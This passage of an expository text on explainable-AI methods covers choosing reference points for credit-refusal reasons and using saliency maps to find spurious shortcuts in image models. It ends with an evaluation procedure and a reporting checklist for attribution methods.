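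A distant reference can change the first reason in the letter. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the log-odds by 0.3 and each recent inquiry raises them by 0.4. The applicant has two years of history and five inquiries.

| Reference applicant | Score for credit history | Score for inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, 2 inquiries | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 years, 2 inquiries, just approved | 0.6 | 1.2 |

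Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the procedure's choices the purpose of the notice can justify. They support a reference close to the passing standard because the notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it and should help the applicant qualify. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their demonstration doesn't use one. One of the commentary's two example methods also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rule permits a near-threshold reference without requiring it.

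Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each on its own.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
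| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit, correcting only one of these would still lead to a refusal, while correcting either of the omitted factors would lead to approval. The letter would also give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for errors.

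Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work. When either of two faults is enough for the full penalty, as in the capped model, neither would appear in the letter. Dividing the joint effect between factors is defensible if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility, but the regulation doesn't define the term that way. A sensible precaution is to calculate both columns and have a person review cases where the reasons differ.

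There is little evidence that such letters help applicants. Nair and colleagues used simulated data and did not test notices on people. A lender could at least set each named factor to the value of someone who barely qualified, rerun the model and count how many applicants would then qualify.

A lender can explain some refusals without an attribution method. If a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the CFPB requires the lender to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. When the model adds up points for each factor, the lender can compare the points directly.

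### A developer looking for an unknown shortcut

A developer suspects that an image model relies on something irrelevant but doesn't know what, and needs a saliency method mainly to suggest suspects.

At this stage there is no particular feature to remove, and no single replacement value suits every possibility. A black patch can hide a pale watermark but barely changes a dark border. Running the method with both dark and light replacements lowers the risk of missing either feature. Once there is a specific feature to test, the replacement should be the same picture without it, such as the photograph before anyone added the watermark.

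The developer has full access to the model, so the main constraint is the number of images. At the speeds that Boggust and colleagues measured, Kernel SHAP would need almost six days for 50,000 photographs and the vanilla gradient about eight minutes. The developer can still use a slow method on a small sample. Random variation between runs may even help. Boggust and colleagues interviewed one developer who welcomed this variation because different runs could reveal different features that were each enough for the prediction.

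In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on artefacts they had planted in the data. The explanations, including saliency maps, were ineffective when the user did not know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes marked an artefact as important in models that did not rely on it.

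Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm in their 2026 watermark experiments, described earlier. A developer therefore needs to know how often a method marks harmless objects and how often it marks real shortcuts.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prominent objects in a dataset are shortcuts and that a method marks 90 of these shortcuts. If it also marks 85 per cent of the harmless objects, it produces 765 false alarms, and only 10.5 per cent of the 855 marked objects are shortcuts, compared with 10 per cent of objects chosen at random. If it instead marks only 10 per cent of the harmless objects, half of the 180 marked objects are shortcuts, and the maps save a great deal of work.

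To estimate both rates, the developer can train two versions of the model, one on data where a planted object goes with a particular label and one on data where it appears equally often with every label. Colleagues who don't know which model is which then look at maps from both and say which model uses the object. If they do no better than guessing, the method is unsuitable for this search, however clearly it marks the object. The planted objects should vary in size, brightness and position, because a method that reveals a model's use of a bright corner tag may not reveal its use of a faint texture.

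Even a good result identifies only possible shortcuts, which the developer still has to test. Heatmaps also work poorly for shortcuts that have no location. Blur, contrast or camera type can affect every pixel, so no region stands out. For these, the developer can compare the model's accuracy across cameras, sites or dates, and then alter the property directly.

### A procedure for other users

The three cases suggest an order of work for someone with a different task.

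1. Write down the question and the decision that depends on the answer. If a direct test or the model's confidence can answer it, use that instead of a map.
2. Decide what a feature's absence should mean, and choose the baseline or replacement values to match.
3. Rule out methods that need access you don't have or would take too long.
4. Create test cases with a known answer on your own model, for example by planting a feature.
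5. Run the remaining methods on those cases along with two controls: a map of random scores and an edge detector. For a table or a text, shuffle the scores between features instead of detecting edges.
6. If people will act on the maps, measure whether they decide better with them than without.
7. Confirm each important result by changing the input and running the model again.

The controls show how much of a method's apparent success would occur without any information about the model. With too few cases, though, a method can beat a control by chance. Suppose a method finds the planted feature in 62 of 100 images and an edge detector finds it in 58 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so the method's four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

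Other people also need to know which choices produced the map. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist, published in July 2026, lists five choices for researchers to state, though a given method may involve only some of them.

| Choice | What it specifies | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What a feature's absence means | Baseline Shapley: the lender's score with absent groups set to the reference applicant's values |
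| Reference | What the input is compared with | An applicant just above the passing score |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients: a straight line from an average radiograph |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME: 1,000 random sets of image regions, filled with mid-grey |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the method passes back through the network | Layer-wise relevance propagation: the class score, with no share for constants |
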